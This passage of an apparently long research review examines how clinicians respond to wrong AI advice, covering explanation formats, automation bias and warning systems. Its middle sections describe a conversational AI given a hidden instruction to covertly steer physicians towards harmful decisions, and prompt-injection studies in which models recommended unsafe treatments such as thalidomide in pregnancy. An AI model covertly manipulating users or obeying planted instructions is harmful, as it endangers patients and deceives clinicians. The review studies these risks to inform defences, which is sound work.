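Most of the 21-point loss came from the wrong answer itself, because people who saw no explanation lost 14.6 points. The written explanation went with a further loss of 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, and an extra gain of 4.8 points when it was right. If e is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, a written explanation changes average accuracy by

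4.8 × (1 − e) − 6.5 × e

The net effect of the explanations is positive as long as less than about 42% of the AI's advice is wrong. In the study, one sixth of the advice was wrong, which gives a gain of 2.9 points. An attacker can push that share close to 100% for the images they alter, so a style of explanation that helps people on average could do harm during an attack.

The written explanations more often applied real diagnostic criteria to ambiguous features than cited invented signs of disease, which were rare. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

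The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, and their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. AI help raised accuracy by 21.5 points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any of the four formats.

This is weak evidence that the physicians resisted bad advice, because an accuracy of 11.5% cannot fall by 21 points. A physician who did not recognise a rash and copied the AI's wrong answer would have been wrong before and after seeing it, so the results would show no loss. To allow for the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave it to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. That supports the idea that experience helps, but their measure of deference has a similar problem. They call participants deferential if all their correct answers were on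 images that the AI also got right. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss two images in a row 78% of the time, and could easily count as deferential.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, written by Zewe for MIT, reports that the most deferential users were the least accurate without AI. This finding has the same problem, because people who are bad at the task will usually miss the images the AI got wrong, whether they defer to it or not. Zewe also writes that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose most in that condition, by 25.8 points compared with 17.7 with written explanations, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points against it.

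Written explanations had one apparent benefit for physicians, whose confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI.

### Why the results disagree

Expertise explains some of the variation. Radiologists rejected more wrong advice about X-rays than other physicians did, and medical students relied on the AI more than qualified doctors did. But hospital clinicians, who were right about respiratory failure 73% of the time, became 11 percentage points less accurate with the biased model, while primary care physicians, who were right about skin disease 11.5% of the time, lost almost no accuracy. If expertise were the main reason for the variation, the primary care physicians should have lost more accuracy than the hospital clinicians.

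The type of explanation can't account for that contrast either. With or without a heat map, the primary care physicians' accuracy held steady and the hospital clinicians' accuracy fell. The type of explanation mattered more for lay people, who may find a fluent account easier to follow than a heat map. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians check an explanation against what they already know, whereas lay people use it to form an opinion.

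The order in which clinicians form a judgment and see the AI's advice is a more likely explanation. The intensive-care physicians chose their doses before they saw the AI's, while participants in *Do as AI say* got the advice together with the X-ray. People who see an answer first may anchor on it and look for evidence that fits. Among these researchers, only Xu and colleagues randomised the order. When the AI answered first with a written explanation, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in physicians' defences.

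There is little evidence for that weak point. Xu and colleagues divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, about 19 in each, so a 19-point rise amounts to roughly four people. By the end of the task, average accuracy differed by only 2 points between the two orders, well within the margin of error. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first is still a sensible precaution. Gaube and colleagues suggest a similar one, showing advice only on request.

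Differences in the task probably explain most of the disagreement between the studies. The intensive-care researchers chose doses extreme enough for most specialists to consider inappropriate, and doctors stopped 83% of them. Gaube and colleagues used wrong diagnoses that radiologists had confirmed were plausible, and the radiologists they tested rejected about half. In the dermatology study, the physicians' accuracy was already low, so wrong advice could not reduce it much. An attacker who wants to avoid notice would choose a plausible error, so the rejection rate for plausible diagnoses is the better guide to what a hospital should expect.

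### Liking an explanation and deciding better

Researchers often judge explanations by asking clinicians what they think of them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The table gives the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly.

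| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 91% |
| Understanding | 33 | 76% |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 73% |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Avoiding uncritical acceptance of errors | 6 | 33% |

The last row concerns *automation bias*, accepting a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Only six studies tested it directly. Two found that explanations helped, and both used systems designed to counter the bias, for instance by showing contrasting explanations side by side. Two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

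The 68% figure for decisions is also less encouraging than it looks. In one of the positive studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. Nearly all the improvement came from the prediction, and the heat map's added effect was not statistically significant. Ud Din and colleagues also count higher trust as a positive result, although it is desirable only when the AI is right. They rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, mainly because few clinicians took part, and 33 of the 51 studies had ten or fewer.

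*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), one of the two studies that found harm, shows how far clinicians' approval of an explanation can diverge from their performance with it. Ten clinicians answered questions about an AI that predicts whether a COVID-19 patient needs a hospital bed. For each patient, they saw three explanations: a list of SHAP values, a decision tree and a diagram of linked probabilities. They liked the SHAP values best for their simplicity.

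Half the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some would be, yet they agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. Predictions counted as wrong if they differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, so some of this agreement may have been reasonable. Bergomi and colleagues also had no comparison group without explanations, so they cannot show that the explanations caused the agreement. Their study does show that clinicians can find an explanation clear and helpful while accepting a large share of questionable predictions.

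Clinicians' opinions also didn't match their behaviour in other experiments. The radiologists in *Do as AI say* rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it just as often. The intensive-care physicians gave the explanations an average of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between the physicians' ratings of each type of explanation and how much they looked at it.

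Explanations sometimes improve clinicians' accuracy as well as their trust. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations significantly raised doctors' trust and confidence, but not their accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, and the gain was unrelated to their experience. The 2024 result is evidence that explanations can help specialists, but neither result is specific to cases where the AI was wrong.

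### For and against explanations

Clinicians ask for explanations most when the AI disagrees with them. "How does it know?" asked one clinician quoted in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview studies. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* argues for explanations on safety grounds, citing a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. The visits did predict death, but the predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed. Supporters of explanations think clinicians who can see what a model relies on will catch such problems before patients are harmed.

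Heat maps and similar methods only approximate a model's calculation, which critics regard as a serious flaw. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* replies that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgments. On this view, explanations should be judged by whether they improve decisions. The article cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those with the AI's output alone.

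*To explain or not to explain?* sets out the opponents' view that if developers have shown a system to be accurate, its performance matters more to clinicians than an explanation of how it works. Explanations can also make wrong predictions harder to recognise, and clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. Some clinicians in the interview studies pointed out that nobody demands explanations from doctors, and one said, "We work in a complete black box; they don't question us."

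Part of this dispute depends on who uses the explanation. A closer look at how the model worked revealed its reliance on priests' visits, whereas the clinicians in the respiratory failure study saw one patient at a time. A hospital reviewer who compared hundreds of heat maps from the age-biased model would probably notice that they kept highlighting bone. The case for explanations is therefore stronger in auditing than at the bedside, unless someone has built the model to hide what it does. The opponents' argument also has a gap when it comes to attacks, because a model that is accurate on genuine scans may not be accurate on altered ones.

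Explanations might help more if they prompted clinicians to recheck the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 medical students and doctors who looked for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. The AI's advice was wrong for six of the 24 images. Half the participants could open a card that named a region to check and the signs to look for there, without a heat map or a confidence score. When the AI was wrong, those participants looked back and forth between its answer and the X-ray more often, and spent longer on the X-ray. An exploratory analysis suggested that they were also less likely to accept wrong advice unchecked. But the main results concern where people looked, and the study of altered mammograms showed that looking longer does not guarantee a more accurate reading.

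## Physicians covertly steered by a conversational AI

In the experiments above, researchers wrote the wrong advice in advance. A conversational AI can also respond to a physician's doubts and return to the same suggestion later. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians notice when such an AI has secret instructions to lead them towards harmful decisions. Very few noticed, and physicians made harmful choices in about half of the decisions the AI targeted.

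### One model, two hidden instructions

The 225 physicians came from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines. All had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injuries, strokes and similar emergencies. Each worked through anonymised cases from this field, making a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions with the AI's help.

Every physician unknowingly used the same model under two conditions. A hidden instruction directed the model to steer the physician towards correct options in the aligned condition and towards harmful options in the adversarial condition. Expert consensus determined which options were correct or harmful. The results cover 2,485 decisions that the AI tried to influence.

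| | Aligned AI | Adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Neither | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

After statistical adjustment, physicians made harmful decisions 47 percentage points more often with the adversarial AI than with the helpful one (95% interval 43 to 51). Without any AI, they would probably have made more than 2% harmful decisions and fewer than 83% correct ones, so part of the gap reflects the loss of good advice. But an unaided rate of harmful decisions anywhere near 49% is implausible for specialists in their own field.

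Clinical experience gave no clear protection, so a hospital can't assume that its senior doctors are safe from manipulation. Some physicians did better than others, though, or had cases that were harder to manipulate. Physicians made about 11 decisions each on average, or five or six with each AI if the decisions were divided evenly. If every decision with the adversarial AI had carried the same independent 49% risk, only about five physicians would have avoided making any harmful decisions, but 35 did. Hospitals would benefit from knowing what those 35 had in common.

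Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and the other 49 reported something unusual. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation.

Columbia DBMI credited expert knowledge for physicians' resilience to wrong advice in the dermatology study. The neurocritical care physicians also had expert knowledge, but it did not protect most of them from an AI trying to mislead them.

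### Why the AI's own explanation is no check

When an AI misdiagnoses an altered X-ray, the radiologist can still examine the image, and the alteration does not affect the radiologist's own judgment of it. In a conversation, the manipulation is in the reasons the AI gives the physician. For example, a physician worried about a drug's side effects may get a fluent argument for ignoring them, and its only flaw may be what it omits.

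Asking the AI to justify its advice doesn't solve the problem, because the hidden instruction also shapes the justification. Let M be the model, h the hidden instruction and c the case:

advice = M(h, c)

explanation = M(h, c, advice, "why?")

Since h is an input to both, an explanation that agrees with the advice is no evidence that the advice is sound. An independent check has to leave h out:

check = M(c, advice)

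In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) planted misleading passages in medical cases and selected the cases in which the AI had followed the passage to a wrong answer. They then asked the same model to check the passage against the patient's findings in a separate step. It rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of these cases. The model could usually recognise the bad advice when asked to check it, but had not done so while answering from a record that contained it.

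Adding more AI advisers doesn't help if they all read the same text. Sakib and colleagues tested MDAgents, a system that can assign a case to a team of language-model agents who discuss it. With Llama-3.3-70B as the underlying model, an attack raised the share of records in which most agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer from about a fifth to almost two thirds. A physician who saw four agents agree might mistake this for four independent opinions, although all four had read the same planted passage.

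Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably improve its accuracy under attack. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, step-by-step reasoning raised one attacked model's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered another's from 50% to 37%.

Even without an attacker, an AI can present someone else's mistake as its own conclusion. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult published cases along with a clinician's misguided plan, and told them to do their own analysis. Over 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the suggestions that expert raters had judged potentially fatal. GPT-5 repeated 26% at its high reasoning setting, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues point out that a clinician would have difficulty detecting this because the repeated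 suggestion looks like independent reasoning.

They found that keeping only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the average rate of potentially fatal suggestions from 32% to 5%. This filter worked because the models copied the clinician's mistakes inconsistently. A model may follow a deliberate instruction more consistently, so the filter might be less effective against an attack.

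### Instructions planted by outsiders

Barrit and colleagues controlled the AI's instructions, as a vendor or a dishonest employee could. An outsider can sometimes achieve a similar result by *prompt injection*, which means adding text to what the model reads to change its answer. The text may be in a document, or malicious software may add it to the user's message before it reaches the model.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested prompt injection in 216 simulated consultations between a patient and an AI. Of the 108 consultations that contained an injection, 102 led to an unsafe recommendation (94.4%, the paper's headline success rate). Four of the 108 controls also did. The unsafe recommendation was still there two turns later in 75 of the 108 attacked consultations, after the simulated patient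 had asked about safety.

The main experiment used three small, inexpensive models. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave unsafe advice in every attacked consultation, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 83%. Lee and colleagues also tried a refined attack on the flagship models of October 2025, in a single scenario. The aim was to make the AI recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The attack worked in all five attempts on each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With only five attempts per model, even five successes could plausibly reflect a true success rate as low as 48%.

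No physician took part, so the study measures what a model recommends, not how anyone acts on it. Barrit and colleagues measured the effect on physicians, but they used an instruction they had built into the system themselves. No one has yet shown that an outsider's text can make an AI steer a physician through a whole series of decisions.

#### Newer models

Newer models resist many attacks better, but the improvement is uneven. In a large public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which was not about medicine, 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. But 0.5% of 12,000 attempts is about 60 successful attacks. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, found no consistent advantage for newer or more capable models. 12.6% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, about half the rate for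 GPT-5, but only 8.4% succeeded against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

Low attack success rates on general tests may also understate the risk in medicine. Many such tests use an injection that makes the model abandon the user's task, which is easy to recognise. Someone attacking a medical system would more likely want a normal-looking answer with the wrong drug in it. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of goal on general language tasks, giving the attacker three attempts each time. Attacks on all seven models succeeded more often, by 9 to 36 percentage points, when the attacker wanted an incorrect answer that resembled a legitimate one. The success rate rose from 3.2% to 36.7% for one model that its developers had trained specifically to resist injection.

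In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a fabricated clinician's opinion led the AI to switch about 30% of its initially correct decisions to the wrong answer the opinion supported. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that medical agents built on models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were generally more vulnerable to instructions in the user's own message than to instructions in other material the agents read. A hospital that tested only for tampered documents could therefore underestimate the danger.

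Brief reminders to verify or escalate unsafe instructions offer some protection. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* describes a test of 20 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models on cases that included such instructions. The reminders reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. When the researchers ran the same case ten times, about a fifth of these ten-run sets contained more than one type of response, so one safe answer is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

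### Would training or experience expose the problem?

Physicians who have learned how language models fail might be harder to steer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians received unmodified suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases.

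Three assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with unmodified suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the flawed suggestions lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the flawed-suggestion group did not see the errors.

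The course evidently did not make physicians immune. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. The errors in these suggestions were also set in advance, with no hidden aim behind them and no replies to physicians' objections. The adversarial AI in the neurocritical care experiment did far more damage, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

A physician might also learn to distrust an AI after seeing what happens to the patients it assesses. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians across two experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug, then learned whether the patient recovered.

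The labels were meaningless. The drug's effectiveness is the difference between two recovery rates:

effectiveness = P(recovery with the drug) − P(recovery without it)

In the first experiment this was 70% − 20% = 50 points for both groups of patients. In the second it was 70% − 70% = 0, so the drug had no effect in either group. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

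| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels and ended up believing them. Their own choices made the mistake harder to discover, because they left few untreated patients for comparison. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 16 of those treated recovered. Four or five of the six or seven untreated patients also recovered, which is about the same rate.

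The average physician treated about 35 of the 60 patients and left the rest untreated, which is enough to estimate the drug's effect to within about 24 points either way. Outcomes this noisy could not prove that the drug was useless, but they were hard to reconcile with a rating of 68.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease, it may have been sensible for them to trust the classification system, especially if they assumed that someone had already validated the system. In a real hospital, physicians would have medical knowledge to draw on. But they would also see results much later, from patients who differ in many other ways, so those who followed harmful advice would often have no clear outcome to learn from.

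### What an independent detector could show

If neither expertise nor outcomes reliably expose a hostile AI, the warning has to come from outside the conversation. Lee and colleagues doubt that software can filter out bad recommendations after the AI makes them, because they look so much like normal ones, and prefer to stop the injection itself. A detector that finds an injection could give the physician a clear reason for the warning, such as "The referral letter contains a sentence addressed to the AI," which anyone can check by opening the letter.

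Such a flag works only if the planted text looks like an instruction. Some attacks instead use a false clinical opinion, which reads like any other note in the record. In one of Sakib and colleagues' cases, a note that claimed expert backing made the AI recommend reassurance instead of preventive medication for a newborn exposed to HIV. For this type of note, even the best existing defence let 31% of attacks through with one underlying model and 44% with another.

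Their own method checks whether the patient's findings support a sentence, regardless of who wrote it. A language model first separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from clinical judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any judgment supports the AI's answer, a separate step checks every judgment against the findings alone, without access to that answer. The software removes the judgments that fail, and the AI answers again. The table shows how often eight types of attack changed a correct answer from MDAgents to the one the attacker chose.

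| Defence | With Qwen3.8-27B | With Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the AI's instructions | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Best existing detector (PromptArmor) | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Check against the findings | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Accuracy on cases without an attack hardly changed. The check did less well on free-text recommendations, where it reduced the rate of harmful answers from 27–33% to 12–20%. Sakib and colleagues report that it remained effective against attackers who knew about it. Like the knowledge-graph check, it would miss a plausible false test result.

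The published method corrects the AI's answer without involving the physician, but it produces the information needed to write a flag with an explanation. In the newborn's case, the flag could read, "The AI relied on a note advising no treatment. The findings in this record do not support that note." A paediatrician could check this in a minute.

None of this would catch the attack that Barrit and colleagues simulated, because Sakib and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the AI's instructions. Hospitals could guard against such tampering much as they could with scans. The vendor would disclose the instructions, the hospital would approve and sign them, and software would warn if they changed: "The AI's instructions differ from the version approved in March." The physician would only have to stop relying on the AI until someone had read the new version, without judging whether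 it was harmful.

Software could also compare the AI's advice with clinical guidelines, which does not require knowing why the advice is wrong. A flag might read: "The suggested blood-pressure target is below the range in this hospital's guideline for this injury." The comparison must run outside the conversation, on the case and the advice alone, or the hidden instruction could influence it too. However, good physicians often depart from guidelines, so many flags would concern reasonable advice. An attacker could also avoid a flag by steering the physician towards an option that the guideline permits but that is wrong for this patient.

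Biased emphasis is even harder to detect. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) shows that a language model can lead people to worse decisions through wording alone. Every sentence in such a conversation might agree with the guideline and pass a check against a knowledge graph. A second opinion from an AI that has seen the case but not the conversation might reveal the bias, if the physician reads it before deciding.

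No test of these flags with clinicians had turned up by December 2026. Researchers could run one using the design of the neurocritical care experiment. They would randomly give half the physicians the flag under both conditions, then count harmful decisions with the adversarial AI and correct decisions with the aligned one. The closest evidence so far comes from a trial that gave doctors using ChatGPT a traffic-light warning about its advice.

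## A traffic-light warning for doctors using ChatGPT

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether a coloured light beside ChatGPT's advice helps doctors handle errors in that advice. In their randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors who saw the light and an accuracy figure scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw the advice alone. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and the trial did not test a light that came with an explanation.

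### Six cases and three colours

All 72 physicians had training in using language models. Each worked through six written cases and could open a panel with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance, so everyone who opened the panel for a case read the same advice. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

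In the treatment group, the panel also showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, the same figure for every case. A numerical rating of the particular recommendation and a red, orange or green light appeared below it. According to the trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers planned to have three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and to have software average the ratings. The light would be red if the mean was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise.

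Suppose, for illustration, that the benchmark accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 90%, 70% and 50% have a mean of 70%, so the light is red. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 85% have a mean of 90%, so the light is orange. Green requires three ratings of 100%. Unless the raters often give 100%, almost every recommendation will carry a warning.

Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers. According to a later copy of the registration on Syfrah (2026), physicians earned 18 points for the most accurate final diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable one, and fewer for plausible alternatives, findings for and against each diagnosis, and sensible next steps. The 7.6-point gain is therefore in overall score, not in the percentage of patients correctly diagnosed. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be slight or nearly twice the estimate.

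### One average for good and bad advice

The abstract gives a single result for all six cases, without separating correct advice from flawed advice. Let F be the change in score on the three flawed cases and C the change on the three correct ones. Then

(F + C) / 2 = 7.6

If the warning made no difference to the correct cases, it raised scores on the flawed ones by 15.2 points. If it made physicians doubt good advice and cost them 2 points on the correct cases, it raised scores on the flawed ones by 17.2. The trial's average is the same either way, but the two possibilities have different consequences in a hospital where a share e of the advice is wrong:

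average change = e × F + (1 − e) × C

If 5% of the advice is wrong, the first possibility gives a gain of about 0.8 points and the second a loss of about 1 point. The researchers also planned to compare the warning's effect across the three colours, but the abstract does not report this comparison either.

In the same team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed suggestions in half the cases lowered the overall score by 14 points. A gain of 7.6 points would make up just over half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the earlier trial used an older version of ChatGPT and different physicians.

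The trial is also a poor test of the light's accuracy. Every physician saw the same six recommendations, so the trial tested the light on only those six, however many physicians took part. If the three flawed recommendations got red lights and the other three did not, the physicians were responding to a detector that made no errors, whereas any detector used in a hospital will make some.

The trial also cannot separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the light. The figure alone might have made physicians more careful with every recommendation, in which case the light added nothing. To find out, researchers could randomly assign physicians to see the figure, the light, both or neither. A fifth group could see lights of random colours, to test whether physicians use the information in the light or just respond to being reminded that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A sixth could see a reason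 beside the light, such as "The suggested drug is unsafe with this patient's kidney results." A correct reason would give physicians something to check, but a plausible wrong one might lead them to reject good advice.

Another weakness of a fixed accuracy figure is that it stays the same when the AI gets worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which 48 physicians used an AI whose reliability fell over four blocks of cases. Only six reported afterwards that they had noticed, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. During an attack, a label reading "80% accurate" would stay on the screen and might reassure physicians who had begun to doubt the AI.

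### When several models agree

A mean can hide disagreement between the models. Ratings of 100, 100 and 45 have a mean of about 82, which gives an orange light in the example above, even though one model rated the advice far lower than the other two. Many warning systems instead measure disagreement by comparing answers from several models, repeated runs of one model, or slightly altered copies of the same input, as the noise test does with scans.

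*Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026), which tests how a model's answers change when someone recolours a biomedical image, uses a standard formula for this. It relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible diagnoses. With two diagnoses, H is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if it gives each a probability of 50%. When several models assess one patient, the formula is

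disagreement = H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of each model's H

Suppose two models give pneumonia a probability of 90% and a third gives it 10%, with heart failure as the only alternative. The average probability is 63%, which has an entropy of 0.95. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47, so the disagreement is the difference, 0.48. If all three models had given pneumonia 63%, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. All the uncertainty would then come from how hard the patient is for each model to diagnose, rather than from conflict between the models.

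Agreement is reassuring only if the models tend to make different mistakes. If each of three models misses 30% of errors independently of the others, all three miss 2.7% of errors. If they tend to miss the same errors, the figure could be as high as 30%.

In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), when GPT-4 and Claude 3 agreed on a diagnosis, they were right 91.3% of the time on a dataset with more than one type of input and 77.6% of the time on a dataset with only one. When both were wrong, the patient typically had several findings at once, so agreement was least trustworthy in some of the hardest cases. Both models are old, and newer ones will make fewer mistakes, but two of them may still make the same mistake.

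*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study outside medicine, found a clear case of shared error among language models. Three models tried to identify from tutoring transcripts why school pupils had made mistakes in mathematics. The models agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with human experts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their joint answers scored 0.57 against the experts' labels, no better than the best single model's 0.60.

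GPT-5.1 wrote the advice and was also one of the traffic light's three raters. This may have been a minor problem in the trial, because the researchers had added the errors, but in ordinary use GPT-5.1 would be judging its own mistakes.

An attack on the patient's record could mislead all three raters at once, as planted passages often misled teams of AI agents. In the trial, the cases were sound and only the advice contained errors. If the record contains a planted potassium result, advice based on it will match the record, so the raters will have no basis for marking it down, and the light may well stay orange or even turn green. Qazi and colleagues' abstract doesn't report a test of such an attack.

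*Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (2026) gives indirect evidence on this point. Language models read reports on patients' coronary arteries from two tests, a CT scan and an invasive angiogram, in which doctors inject dye through a catheter. The models' uncertainty was high for 63% of the arteries they misread and 49% of those they read correctly, so it gave some warning of misreadings. But the paper's figures imply that only about 13% of the uncertain readings were wrong, compared with 10% of all readings.

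The two tests disagreed in 29% of cases about whether an artery was obstructed, and uncertainty gave no useful warning of these conflicts. Uncertainty was high for 44% of the arteries on which the tests disagreed and 46% of the others. A model can be confident and correct about what a report says even when the report is wrong.

### A list of diagnoses with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single diagnosis with a list and guarantees how often the true diagnosis will be on it. It works with any model that gives each possible diagnosis a probability. The hospital needs a set of calibration cases, patients whose true diagnosis it knows and whose data played no part in training the model. For each one, the software calculates

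s = 1 − p(true diagnosis)

A high score means that the model gave the true diagnosis a low probability. With n cases and a permitted error rate α, the software ranks the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off q. For a new patient, the list contains every diagnosis for which 1 − p is no higher than q.

Suppose a hospital has nine calibration cases and permits an error rate of 20%. The scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.60, and the list will include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 40%. If the model gives a breathless patient a 50% probability of pneumonia, 42% of heart failure and 8% of chronic lung disease, the list contains both pneumonia and heart failure, which warns the doctor that the model's probabilities don't clearly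 favor one diagnosis. For a patient with probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, the list contains only pneumonia.

The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the new patient could swap places with any calibration patient without changing the odds. The new patient's score is then equally likely to fall in any of ten places among the nine calibration scores. In eight of those places it is no higher than q, so the true diagnosis is on the list at least 80% of the time. This holds even for a bad model, though a bad model will produce long lists.

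An attack breaks this assumption because the attacker chooses the alteration to make the true diagnosis look unlikely. Suppose someone alters the second patient's X-ray so that the model gives 3% for pneumonia, 95% for heart failure and 2% for chronic lung disease. Pneumonia, the true diagnosis, now has a score of 0.97, well above the cut-off, and the list contains only heart failure. The physician sees a list that looks certain, but its guarantee no longer applies. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini et al., 2024) reports that attacks often significantly reduce coverage, the share of lists that include the true answer.

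One remedy is to attack the calibration cases too. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) found that users of the method could control coverage under attack by choosing how strongly to attack the calibration data. A suitable choice kept coverage close to the target over a range of attack strengths. But attacking the calibration cases makes every patient's list longer. If q rose to 0.97 in the example, pneumonia would return to the attacked patient's list, but the lists for both patients with unaltered X-rays would include all three diagnoses.

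*The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows that under a strong attack, three conformal methods kept good coverage, but their lists included nearly every possible answer and so would be of no use to a doctor. Qian and Xing found that adversarial training of the model produces shorter lists. Jeary and colleagues used mathematical verification to calculate how much an attack could change the model's outputs, and their lists were shorter than those of earlier robust methods. These protections assume a limit on what the attacker can change.

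The guarantee is also only an average, as *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) acknowledges. If 5% of patients have a rare disease, a method could include the true diagnosis for only 33% of them and 93% of everyone else, and still achieve 90% overall. The paper also assumes that the attacker wants to keep the true answer off the list, but someone who wanted to disrupt a hospital might prefer to make every list long.

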